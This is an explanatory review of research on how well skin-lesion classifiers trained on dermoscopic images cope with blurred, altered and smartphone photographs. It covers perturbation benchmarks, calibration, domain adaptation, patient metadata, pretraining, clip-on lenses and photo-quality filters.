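Roman Maron and colleagues at several German hospitals and research institutes published two studies of skin classifiers' robustness in 2021. One of them, *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, describes a public test based on 319 dermoscopic images from Munich, 194 of melanomas and 125 of nevi, all confirmed by biopsy. The unaltered set is called SAM, for Skin Archive Munich. SAM-C contains versions altered to imitate poor image quality, and SAM-P contains versions with small changes that show how stable a classifier's answers are. All four networks tested were vulnerable to both kinds of change.

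The researchers keep SAM's diagnoses secret and score other groups' answers themselves, which makes it harder to tune a classifier to the test. But SAM contains only dermoscopic images, so it can't show how well a classifier would do on ordinary photographs.

The other study is more useful for judging whether artificial changes predict real ones. Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues, in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, trained three network designs to separate melanomas from nevi in dermoscopic images. They tested the networks on images altered by software, such as rotated or zoomed versions, and on several real photographs of the same lesions. All three designs gave unstable answers on both sets.

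The researchers then tried three remedies:

- *More data augmentation:* the network trains on a wider range of altered images.
- *Test-time augmentation:* the software makes several altered copies of each new image and averages the network's scores for them.
- *Anti-aliasing:* the network smooths its internal feature maps before shrinking them, so that a small shift of the lesion changes the features less.

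All three remedies reduced the instability somewhat without harming performance, but the improvement was larger on the artificial changes and only minor on the real repeat photographs. A developer who tested only on artificial changes would have overestimated how much the remedies help. Those tests may still have been enough to identify the best remedy, since a test can exaggerate the benefits and still rank the remedies correctly.

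### Sixteen of 101 lesions, and 24 of 79

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) ran both kinds of test on images from one source. They trained several networks to separate melanomas from nevi, and trained the main one, Model A, on both dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs. One test set came from patients whom the San Francisco Veterans Affairs Medical Center had referred to dermatologists for a remote opinion. These pictures were taken at clinic visits, so they don't represent the photographs patients take at home.

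The researchers set Model A's threshold at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, where its sensitivity matched that of 14 dermatologists who had judged the same lesions. They then counted the lesions that the model classified differently depending on the version of the image.

| Source of the different versions | Lesions with conflicting answers |
|---|---|
| Software: rotation, horizontal flip, brightness, contrast | 16 of 101 (16%) |
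| Replicate photographs from the same visit | 24 of 79 (30%) |

Every such lesion includes at least one error, because it can't be both a melanoma and a nevus.

Real photographs seem to have caused more conflicts than software did, but the two percentages cover different groups of lesions, because the replicate test could include only lesions with more than one photograph. If all 79 belong to the set of 101, as the paper's description implies, the software changes can have altered the answers for at most 16 of them (20%). The choice of lesions therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, though chance could explain some of it.

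Testing more versions also makes a conflict more likely. If each altered version had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, about 10% of lesions would show a conflict after two versions and 64% after 20. Software can produce many versions of an image, while a clinic usually takes only a few photographs. The gap might have been wider with equal numbers of versions.

The replicates are also a harder test for other reasons. Clinics photograph a lesion from several angles and at several magnifications, sometimes both with and without a dermatoscope. Some of the 24 conflicts may therefore come from a change of optics, and others from a close-up that showed more than an overview. Young and colleagues' software changes included neither blur nor a colour shift, and two of the four, rotation and flipping, are unrelated to image quality. These four changes understated the instability on real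 photographs, but a set with blur, tilt and changes of scale might have come closer.

The software changes usually had little effect on the score. Across three test sets, the median change in Model A's melanoma probability was 0.014. A shift of that size is enough to alter the answer for a lesion with a score of 0.20, just below the threshold, but not for one with a score of 0.60. The number of conflicts therefore depends on how many lesions score near the threshold as well as on how sensitive the network is to the software changes.

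Model A's training data included rotated images and images with altered brightness and contrast, so training on a change does not make a network fully robust to it. Test-time augmentation did not raise Model A's AUC.

The paper counts the two kinds of conflict separately, so we can't tell whether most of the 16 lesions were among the 24. If they were, a software test might identify which lesions will get unstable answers in practice. An app could then alter each picture a few times and, if the answers disagreed, ask for a new photograph or advise a visit to a doctor.

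### When the classifier is too sure of itself

An app could also refer cases to a doctor when the classifier's confidence is low. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Young and colleagues calibrated their networks with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. They chose that number using images set aside during development. On the 101 lesions in the remote-consultation set, Model A's expected accuracy was 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%.

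Every network was less well calibrated on every test set than on the images used to calibrate it. Model A's calibration was also worse on the remote-consultation images than on two sets selected for high quality. One of those two sets consisted of close-ups taken without a dermatoscope, so image type alone can't explain the difference.

Unfamiliar diseases caused a similar problem. Model A was trained only on melanomas and nevi. When Young and colleagues tested it on actinic and seborrhoeic keratoses from the ISIC Archive, it classified many of them as melanoma, with about the same confidence as for real melanomas. Training some networks with an option to abstain from answering didn't make them better at abstaining when they should.

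No perturbation test would have revealed the second failure, because altering a picture of a nevus doesn't turn it into one of a seborrhoeic keratosis.

### A blurred dermoscopic image is still dermoscopic

The main objection to using perturbed dermoscopic images to predict failures on phone photographs is that the perturbations leave the optics unchanged. The dermatoscope has already removed surface glare, lit the lesion evenly and made the pigment network visible. Darkening that image or shifting the lesion to one side in software produces a poor dermoscopic image rather than a phone photograph.

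Strong blur reproduces only part of the change from a dermoscopic image to a smartphone photograph. It wipes out the pigment network, much as an ordinary photograph does. But a sharp close-up also shows surface texture and the surrounding skin, which a classifier could use, and a blurred dermoscopic image shows neither well.

Davis, Pei and colleagues (2026) assume in *A 65 nm Multi-Modal Bayesian Inference Engine* that altered dermoscopic images can stand in for home photographs. They designed a chip that would let people check their skin at home without sending pictures to a server. The chip runs the last three layers of a classifier as a Bayesian network. The network draws many of its internal numbers at random, repeats the calculation 20 times and measures uncertainty by how much the results differ. Each random number comes from a mixture of several bell curves, whereas earlier chips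 used only one.

To test the classifier for home use, the researchers altered dermoscopic images from the ISIC 2018 competition by adding motion blur, moving the lesion away from the centre and darkening the picture. They call the off-centre images "focus misalignment", although moving a lesion sideways doesn't put it out of focus. Compared with a network that used single bell curves, the new network retained accuracy 1.6 times as well under blur, 2.5 times as well with off-centre lesions and 1.5 times as well in dim images.

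These results support the claim that the new design handles three faults in dermoscopic images better. They don't show that it would work on photographs taken at home, because the researchers tested none. Both networks received their features from the same fixed 50-layer network. If those features miss what an ordinary photograph shows, a better estimate of uncertainty in the last layers can't recover the missing information, though it might help the chip withhold an answer when it should.

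The same assumption appears in work on other skin diseases. *FOSSIL* (2025) tested an mpox classifier on compressed, blurred, and brighter or darker images to imitate diagnosis by phone. The AUC stayed above 0.975, and the paper concludes that the classifier is practical for remote use. That conclusion needs evidence from real photographs taken in such conditions.

Perturbation tests are still worth running. The lower AUCs on poor dermoscopic images in Danish general practice suggest that poor capture causes errors, and software can simulate some of these faults in minutes on images that already have diagnoses. A classifier whose output changes when someone rotates the image is not ready for use with any camera.

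The tests can also expose weaknesses that come from how a model was trained. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) applied 40 perturbations to large medical models across eight types of image. Models adapted with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters, lost nearly twice as much performance as models with all their parameters retrained. A developer could act on that result before collecting new photographs.

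Failing a perturbation test is therefore more informative than passing one, as long as the changes are realistic. A classifier could pass every blur and brightness test and still show the loss of AUC that Vollmer and colleagues measured when they compared close-ups with dermoscopic images of the same lesions.

### A test that would settle the question

Researchers could find out how well blur and colour perturbations predict failures by scoring many classifiers on dermoscopic images, on altered copies of those images, and on close-up photographs of the same lesions. If the perturbations predict failures well, the classifiers that do best on the altered copies should also do best on the photographs.

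The AUCs for these five classifiers are invented.

| Classifier | Original dermoscopic images | Altered dermoscopic images | Photographs of the same lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| W | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| X | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Y | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Five classifiers form ten pairs, and eight of those pairs rank in the same order on the altered images as on the photographs. The other two are reversed because X ranks first on the altered images but third on the photographs. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no better agreement than chance.

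Ranking the classifiers by their performance on the original images put only five of the ten pairs in the right order, a tau of 0. This comparison is needed because a generally better classifier may do better on every kind of image. If the original images had also given a tau of 0.6, altering them would not have improved the forecast.

A test on altered images can rank classifiers well and still give a wrong estimate of how much performance drops on photographs. In this example, AUC falls by an average of about 0.09 on the altered images and 0.16 on the photographs. A developer could use the test to reject Z but not to estimate how well V would work in an app. Choosing X because it did best on the altered images would also be a mistake.

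Five classifiers are too few for a real study. Of the 120 possible ways to rank them, 14 would give a tau of 0.6 or more against their ranking on photographs, so a tau that high would arise by chance about 12% of the time. A useful study would need dozens of classifiers with different designs and training images, and would have to note which ones had trained on the perturbations used in the test. It should also compare sensitivities at a fixed threshold.

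MILK10k and MRA-MIDAS already contain suitable pairs of dermoscopic images and photographs. The photographs come mainly from clinics, so a study using these datasets would test whether perturbations predict the effect of removing the dermatoscope. Predicting how classifiers perform on home photographs would also require patients' own pictures of the same lesions.

No published study appears to have run this test on skin images. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) comes fairly close. The study trained classifiers to rely less on artefacts, such as rulers and ink marks, then tested them on sets designed to expose that reliance and on four outside sets, including the smartphone photographs in PAD-UFES-20. The training improved results on PAD-UFES-20, but results on the outside sets were very noisy and depended on the technique. The study examined artefacts rather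 than blur or colour, and it didn't use paired images.

### Ranking tests on other kinds of image

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on microscope images, using 30 trained networks. They compared errors on altered images with errors on a separate test set, and did the same for unaltered images. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

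| Collection | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (lymph node tissue) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LocalTCT (cervical cells, tested on new hospitals) | −0.02 | 0.45 |

Performance on altered images was moderately helpful in predicting which network would do best at the new hospitals, while performance on unaltered images was no help. The correlation of 0.45 for altered images accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the networks' errors. All the hospitals used microscopes, so the test did not involve a change comparable to switching from a dermatoscope to a phone.

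Perturbations were worse at predicting failures on chest X-rays. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained 18 pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one of two scanner groups and tested them on the other. They tried five standard perturbations, including blur, brightness and contrast. The best, sharpening, had a correlation of 0.30 with the real changes in performance and a tau of 0.13, so it ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly.

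The perturbations also underestimated the drop in one direction. In the other direction, performance on the new scanner improved, which the perturbations did not predict.

Stammel and colleagues did much better with a generative model trained on images from both scanner groups to redraw an X-ray as though the other scanner had taken it. The correlation rose to 0.93 and tau to 0.49, which means about 75% of pairs were in the right order. The correlation looks stronger than the ranking, probably because the researchers pooled the results for both directions. A method that correctly predicts a rise in one direction and a fall in the other gets a high correlation even if it often misorders the classifiers within each.

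An equivalent for skin would redraw a dermoscopic image as a close-up photograph. Training the generative model would require both kinds of image, but not their diagnoses. A dermatoscope and a bare phone differ far more than two chest X-ray scanners do, and the model would have to generate surface texture that the dermatoscope never recorded. Researchers would therefore need to check its output against real pairs of images of the same lesion before trusting the results.

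Studies of everyday photographs help explain why perturbations sometimes predict real failures. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost under each of 40 artificial changes. They sorted the changes into six groups, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Losses under two changes from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for changes from different groups. A network's resistance to one kind of blur therefore predicts its resistance to another fairly well, but predicts almost nothing about how it handles colour.

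The choice of changes also affected how well a test predicted losses on real photographs. One set of real photographs, ObjectNet, shows household objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. The average correlation with losses on ObjectNet was 0.695 for tests made of six changes from only two groups, and 0.757 for tests that took one change from each of the six groups. Real photographs usually differ in several ways at once, so a broad test is probably more likely to include the differences that matter. By that standard, the four changes that Young and colleagues used were a narrow selection.

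*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports a less encouraging result, that resistance to artificial changes did not bring resistance to real ones. It uses a stricter standard, counting a network as resistant only if it does better on the new photographs than its accuracy on familiar ones would predict. Perturbation tests may therefore help to choose among existing networks, even if training a network to pass them does little to improve its performance on real photographs. The small gains on repeat photographs in Maron and colleagues' study fit that explanation.

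### Identical scores, different weaknesses

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a reason to test each classifier separately. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. Two networks with the same design and training images can differ in this way because training starts from random numbers.

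The paper doesn't show that blur, colour or a new camera causes skin classifiers to fail. Its skin experiment compared ten nearly identical models across skin types, and its experiment with an unfamiliar camera used photographs of the retina.

In the paper's tests on everyday photographs, networks trained with the same procedure differed in how well they withstood artificial changes to the images, and a network's result on one such test was only weakly related to its result on another. A developer who retrains a skin classifier, even on the same images, would therefore have to repeat both the perturbation tests and the tests on real photographs.

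## What makes classifiers work better on smartphone photographs?

Lowering the threshold is the easiest fix, but in the Heidelberg study it eliminated only a third of the extra misses on close-up photographs. To eliminate more of them, developers have to change the classifier, the information it receives or the photograph.

| Remedy | What it requires | Tested on photographs that patients took? |
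|---|---|---|
| Training on photographs | Thousands of photographs with reliable diagnoses, or hundreds for fine-tuning | Yes, but for skin conditions in general, not cancer |
| Domain adaptation, which makes a model's internal features similar for dermoscopic images and photographs | Photographs from the new setting, often without diagnoses | Apparently not |
| Adding facts about the patient and the lesion | Answers from the user, or medical records | No |
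| Pretraining on many kinds of skin image | Very large image collections and a lot of computing | Apparently not |
| A clip-on lens | A cheap accessory and some practice | No |
| Rejecting poor photographs | Users who are able to take a better one | Yes, but without a cancer classifier |

### Training on photographs

Wong, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, trained a network on images from dermatology visits at Duke University. The 6,819 images showed 7,196 lesions diagnosed by biopsy, 57% of them malignant. All were taken with smartphones or similar devices, about 91% without a dermatoscope and the rest with one. The images came from clinic records, so they don't represent what patients take at home.

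A quarter of the lesions covered less than about 96 by 96 pixels, in pictures that averaged roughly 2,800 by 2,800. Shrinking a whole picture to 224 pixels across would leave such a lesion about 8 pixels wide. The Duke team therefore used two networks, one to find the lesion and one to score it. Training the first network required a dermatologist to draw a box around every lesion by hand.

The system had an AUC of 0.788. At a threshold of 0.5, its sensitivity was 78.9% and its specificity was 63.8%. It classified 71.3% of the 488 test images correctly, compared with 77.9%, 69.9% and 71.9% for three dermatologists who judged the same images.

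Moleanalyzer pro, which had trained only on dermoscopic images, reached almost the same AUC on the Heidelberg close-ups (0.780), but its sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 was only 60.5%. Training on photographs may therefore have helped more with placing scores on the correct side of the threshold than with ranking lesions. The two hospitals' lesions differed, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that training on a modest set of photographs can produce about the same AUC as training on the 129,487 images used for Moleanalyzer pro. Wong and colleagues found no significant improvement from labelling more than about 5,100 of their own images.

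Dermoscopic images can still help in training. The Duke team reports that adding some to the photographs improved the network, even though the two sets of images showed different lesions.

Fine-tuning an existing dermoscopic classifier takes fewer photographs. In the DDI study, fine-tuning on about 390 photographs taken by clinic staff greatly improved the HAM10000 network on dark skin but barely improved it on light skin. The only measured gain on patients' own photographs is for Google's classifier for general skin conditions. Its accuracy on them rose by about 10 percentage points after retraining on selected Stanford cases.

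Both of those tests used new photographs from the same clinics that supplied the extra training photographs. A gain in one clinic may not carry over to another. For example, Bezerra and colleagues found that networks trained on PAD-UFES-20 performed poorly on pictures from another Brazilian hospital.

### How domain-adversarial training works

Diagnoses are the expensive part of a training set because reliable ones require a biopsy. Unsupervised domain adaptation is meant to work with undiagnosed photographs. The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

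A DANN has three parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, the diagnosis part turns those numbers into a malignancy score, and the type detector uses the same numbers to guess whether the image is dermoscopic or a photograph. Training repeats these steps:

1. The software takes a batch of dermoscopic images with diagnoses and photographs without them.
2. The feature extractor calculates features for every image.
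3. The diagnosis part scores the dermoscopic images, and the software measures its error. The photographs skip this step.
4. The type detector guesses the type of every image, and the software measures that error too.
5. The software adjusts the diagnosis part and the type detector so that each makes smaller errors.
6. It adjusts the feature extractor so that the diagnosis error falls but the type detector's error rises.

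If training succeeds, the type detector does little better than chance, which means the features no longer reveal the image type. Developers then discard the detector and use the other two parts.

In step 6, the software tries to minimise

diagnosis error − λ × type error,

where λ (lambda) sets how much weight to give to hiding the image type. Consider a feature that responds to the pigment network. It helps with diagnosis, but it also gives dermoscopic images away. Suppose that strengthening this feature would lower the diagnosis error by 0.02 and the type error by 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the total changes by −0.02 + 0.005, or −0.015, so training strengthens the feature. With λ at 1, the total changes by −0.02 + 0.05, or +0.03, so training weakens it. A DANN can therefore discard information that a doctor would want it to keep.

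Hiding the image type also doesn't guarantee correct diagnoses. If 10% of the dermoscopic images show melanoma but 50% of the photographs do, the overall features of the two sets can match only if the model gives many melanomas in the photographs the features of harmless moles. Adaptation designed for an acquisition shift can therefore make the classifier worse when there is also a large case-mix shift.

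### How much domain adaptation helps

The results are most consistent within dermoscopy. Chamarthi and colleagues tried eight adaptation methods on ten groups of dermoscopic images that differed from the training group in age, body site or clinic. Three methods, including DANN, improved the results in all ten groups.

The researchers measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged lesions that are melanomas, averaged over all thresholds. Guessing would give an average precision equal to the proportion of melanomas, which was 0.41 in the Barcelona images and 0.31 in the New York images. DANN raised average precision from 0.57 to 0.74 on the Barcelona images and from 0.34 to 0.44 on the New York images. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers kept the best of 20 rounds of training each time and may have chosen it using the new clinic's diagnoses, which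 a real user of the method wouldn't have.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested DANN between dermoscopic images and photographs, using networks trained to separate melanomas from nevi. The photographs came from PAD-UFES-20, Fitzpatrick17k (pictures from online medical atlases) and Derm7pt (close-ups paired with dermoscopic images of the same lesions). Each table cell gives the AUC without adaptation and then with it.

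| Dermoscopic training images | PAD-UFES-20 | Fitzpatrick17k | Derm7pt close-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 | 0.600 → 0.722 | 0.815 → 0.855 | 0.708 → 0.731 |
| ISIC 2020 | 0.784 → 0.826 | 0.677 → 0.842 | 0.585 → 0.644 |
| Derm7pt | 0.551 → 0.686 | 0.727 → 0.848 | 0.690 → 0.725 |

Adaptation from dermoscopic images to photographs raised AUC in all nine cases, by an average of 0.08. Adaptation from photographs to dermoscopic images did not help on average, and it lowered AUC in four of nine cases.

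The gain was only 0.035 when both the training images and the photographs came from Derm7pt. Those two sets show the same lesions, so some of the larger gains elsewhere may have come from adapting to other differences between the collections. The figures for PAD-UFES-20 are rough because its test portion contained only about ten melanomas. Wang and colleagues also shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail that dermoscopy adds, so the gains could be quite different at normal resolution.

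A research group in Manchester has published three studies of the same problem, with conflicting results. In *Domain Adaptation for Skin Lesion*, Sultana, Lu and colleagues (2025) assembled IMPS, a varied collection of close-ups from existing datasets, to test classifiers trained on dermoscopic images. Unsupervised methods, particularly DANN, generalised better to IMPS than supervised ones, which is surprising because supervised methods also use diagnoses for the photographs. The supervised methods may have done worse because they fitted the diagnosed photographs too closely.

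In the second study, a supervised method did best. Sultana, Lu and colleagues, in *Selective Alignment Transfer for Domain Adaptation in Skin Lesion Analysis*, moved a network from Derm7pt's dermoscopic images to its close-ups. The AUC on close-ups was 0.683 without adaptation, 0.746 with DANN (0.727 elsewhere in the paper) and 0.825 with their own method, which uses diagnoses for both kinds of image to learn which features to emphasise. The test set had only about 38 melanomas and 95 nevi, so each AUC could be off by as much as 0.1, and DANN's advantage over no adaptation could easily be chance.

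The third study, *CoFiDA-M*, had the hardest test. Sultana, Yap and colleagues (2026) adapted networks from MILK10k's dermoscopic images to its close-ups, then tested whether they could tell melanoma from everything else in photographs from three other collections, without adapting them again.

| Method | MILK10k close-ups | MIDAS | Derm7pt close-ups | Fitzpatrick17k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.750 | 0.515 | 0.529 | 0.542 |
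| DANN | 0.768 | 0.564 | 0.438 | 0.552 |
| CoFiDA-M | 0.839 | 0.697 | 0.505 | 0.659 |

DANN slightly improved the AUC on MILK10k, but on the three new collections its AUC averaged 0.52, which is close to guessing and no better than the unadapted network's 0.53. Wang and colleagues had adapted their networks to undiagnosed photographs from the same collection as their test images. The gains from DANN may therefore depend on having photographs from the place where people will use the classifier, which for an app would mean photographs from its own users.

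CoFiDA-M, the group's new method, uses medical concepts such as ulceration to connect the two kinds of image. An existing model, MONET, estimates how likely each training image is to show each concept. A "teacher" network uses these estimates to adjust its features, and a "student" network learns to reproduce the adjusted features from the image alone. An app would run only the student, so users would not have to describe the lesion.

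CoFiDA-M improved the AUC on two of the three new collections, though 0.66 to 0.70 is still poor. It also raised average sensitivity for melanoma on photographs from 56% to 78%, but that figure is misleading by itself. On the Derm7pt close-ups, it detected 91% of melanomas with an AUC of 0.505, barely better than chance, so it must have flagged most of the harmless lesions too.

### Adding facts about the patient and the lesion

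A photograph can't show whether a lesion itches or has grown in the past month. GAMF-Net, a classifier by Zhuo and colleagues, combines a smartphone photograph from PAD-UFES-20 with ten facts: the patient's age, any history of skin cancer, any history of other cancer, the lesion's location on the body, and whether the lesion is raised, itches, hurts, bleeds, has grown or has changed.

The network calculates scores for six diagnoses from the photograph. The facts then add to or subtract from each score, and if they are all missing, the scores stay the same. Using the facts raised the share of lesions correctly identified, averaged across the six diagnoses, from 61.5% to 70.1%. Simply joining the facts to the image features raised it only to 61.7%, so the way the software combines the two matters.

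Wong and colleagues also added patient information, but their AUC barely changed, from 0.788 to 0.792. The type of information may explain why it helped so little. The Duke information came from medical records and covered age, sex, earlier diagnoses and medication, but not symptoms such as bleeding or itching. In GAMF-Net, facts about the lesion itself helped more than age or cancer history. The questionnaire that improved SkinVision's results also covered the lesion and the patient's symptoms.

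GAMF-Net did not find more squamous cell carcinomas than the version that used photographs alone. It correctly labelled only 64 of the 192 photographs of this cancer, but it labelled another 96 as basal cell carcinoma and 27 as actinic keratosis, a precancer. It therefore gave all but five of the photographs a diagnosis that calls for medical attention.

Clinical teams took the photographs and recorded the answers during appointments, so the gain may not carry over to an app. A worried user might report changes that a nurse would not record. The network's input also marks which answers are missing. If staff filled in more answers for suspicious lesions, the network could have learned to use missing answers as a clue to the diagnosis, and that clue would disappear in an app that requires every answer.

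### Pretraining on many kinds of skin image

Pretraining teaches a network general features from a large collection of images, often without diagnosis labels, before developers train it for a particular diagnosis. In the BenchMD experiments, pretraining a network to fill in hidden parts of dermoscopic images raised the AUC on smartphone photographs by about 0.2, one of the largest gains from any remedy. PanDerm extends pretraining to several kinds of skin image, including ordinary photographs.

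In the *JAMA Dermatology* study, Julien Anriot and colleagues in Lyon compared PanDerm's two versions with 652 physicians at sorting 1,117 cases into nine diagnostic categories. According to The ASCO Post, each case had at least one photograph, one dermoscopic image and details about the patient, and the set was chosen to include rare and difficult lesions.

| Reader or model | Correct diagnoses |
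|---|---|
| Physicians with less than a year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with more than ten years of experience | 74.2% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details added | 66.3% |

PanDerm did worse when researchers added photographs and patient details to its input. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) quotes their explanation that PanDerm had trained on close-ups, while the test photographs were more distant and complex. That would fit the MIDAS results, in which DeepDerm recognised fewer cancers from 30 cm than from 15 cm. But PanDerm received the photographs and patient details together, so either could have caused the drop.

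The added information also made PanDerm more likely to call a lesion benign. It correctly identified 97% of benign lesions instead of 94%, but its balanced accuracy did not improve, so it must have detected fewer cancers.

A broadly pretrained model can evidently still do worse on unfamiliar photographs. The study didn't test PanDerm on photographs alone, so it doesn't show how well the model would work in an app. It does show that developers should check whether a second picture helps before asking users for one. Combining both views in MIDAS didn't clearly help either.

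### Clip-on lenses

Another approach is to make the phone's picture more like a dermoscopic image. In *The Role in Teledermoscopy of an Inexpensive and Easy-to-Use Smartphone Device*, Veronese, Branciforti and colleagues (2021) tested the Nurugo Derma, a cheap magnifying lens that clips onto a phone and uses its flash. At a hospital in Novara, Italy, clinicians used both this lens and a standard dermatoscope to image 78 lesions (18 melanomas, 39 nevi and 21 seborrhoeic keratoses).

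The researchers trained three networks on 600 dermoscopic images from the ISIC Archive and averaged their scores. This combination was 83.9% accurate on the pictures from the clip-on lens, with 72.4% sensitivity and 97.3% specificity for melanoma. The best accuracy on the dermatoscope's pictures was only 70.4%.

The cheap lens probably doesn't take better pictures than the dermatoscope. Three dermatologists did slightly worse with images from the lens, and 78 lesions are too few for a precise comparison. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper's abstract reports accuracy of up to 80% with the lens, and no whole number of melanomas out of 18 gives a sensitivity of 72.4%. The researchers took several pictures of large lesions, so they may have counted some lesions more than once.

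The lens also doesn't polarise light, so it can't remove surface glare by itself. To take the pictures, the clinicians had to hold a laboratory glass slide against the skin with a liquid underneath, and glare still limited the usable view to a circle a few millimetres across. Someone using the lens at home without a slide would get a magnified picture of the skin's surface. The study therefore shows that a clinician can do dermoscopy with very cheap parts, but not that the lens would help patients.

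### Rejecting poor photographs

An app can also check the quality of a photograph and ask for another if it is too poor. In *Beyond Blur*, Engel (2026) tested such a filter on the public's own photographs in SCIN. Each SCIN case has up to three photographs, which may include a close-up, an angled view and a view from a distance.

The filter detects the fine lines that cross normal skin, which disappear when a picture is out of focus or badly lit. A network rates how clearly these lines show in each part of a photograph. A simple formula then combines 27 measurements from the three views into a score for the whole case. Clear lines raise the score in a close-up but lower it slightly in a distant view, where they are probably a sign that the user stood too close to show the surrounding area.

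Engel compared the filter with three dermatologists' votes on whether each case was usable. Rejecting a usable case can delay care, while accepting a poor one mostly wastes a doctor's time, so Engel set the threshold to accept at least 90% of usable cases, even when the dermatologists disagreed.

| Dermatologists' votes | Usable, accepted | Usable, rejected | Unusable, accepted | Unusable, rejected |
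|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 208 | 23 | 50 | 50 |
| Unanimous | 294 | 18 | 7 | 38 |

The filter rejected only 8% of the usable cases. But usable cases were much more common than unusable ones, so they made up 41 of the 129 rejections. About a third of the people asked to try again would have done so unnecessarily.

Members of the public took these photographs, so the test is more relevant to apps than most. But the dermatologists judged only whether a person could assess the pictures, and Engel did not test whether the filter makes a cancer classifier more accurate.

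ModelDerm's results on the internet forum give a rough idea of how a filter could affect cancer detection. Of the 1,282 pictures, 495 were inadequate. The published percentages imply that ModelDerm caught 63 of the 85 cancers in the adequate pictures and 20 of the 38 in the inadequate ones. The table shows estimated results for an app with ModelDerm's accuracy under different ways of handling the inadequate pictures.

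| What happens with the 495 inadequate pictures | People with cancer who get a warning or see a doctor, of 123 | People without cancer who do, of 1,159 |
|---|---|---|
| The app scores them anyway | 83 | 268 |
| The app rejects them, and nobody tries again | 63 | 189 |
| The app rejects them, and everyone sends an adequate picture | 91 | 312 |
| The app tells all 495 people to see a doctor | 101 | 646 |

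Rejecting inadequate pictures without replacing them would raise the app's measured sensitivity, but 20 fewer people with cancer would get a warning. Rejecting them would increase the number of people with cancer who get a warning only if more than about 71% of the people whose pictures were rejected then submitted an adequate one.

The figures in the third row hold only if ModelDerm does as well on the new pictures as on those that were adequate from the start. It may do worse, because some lesions are hard to photograph however often someone tries. A person who lives alone may never get a sharp picture of a mole on their back. Sending everyone with an inadequate picture to a doctor would protect these people, but it would lead to about 380 more visits for harmless spots than scoring the pictures anyway.
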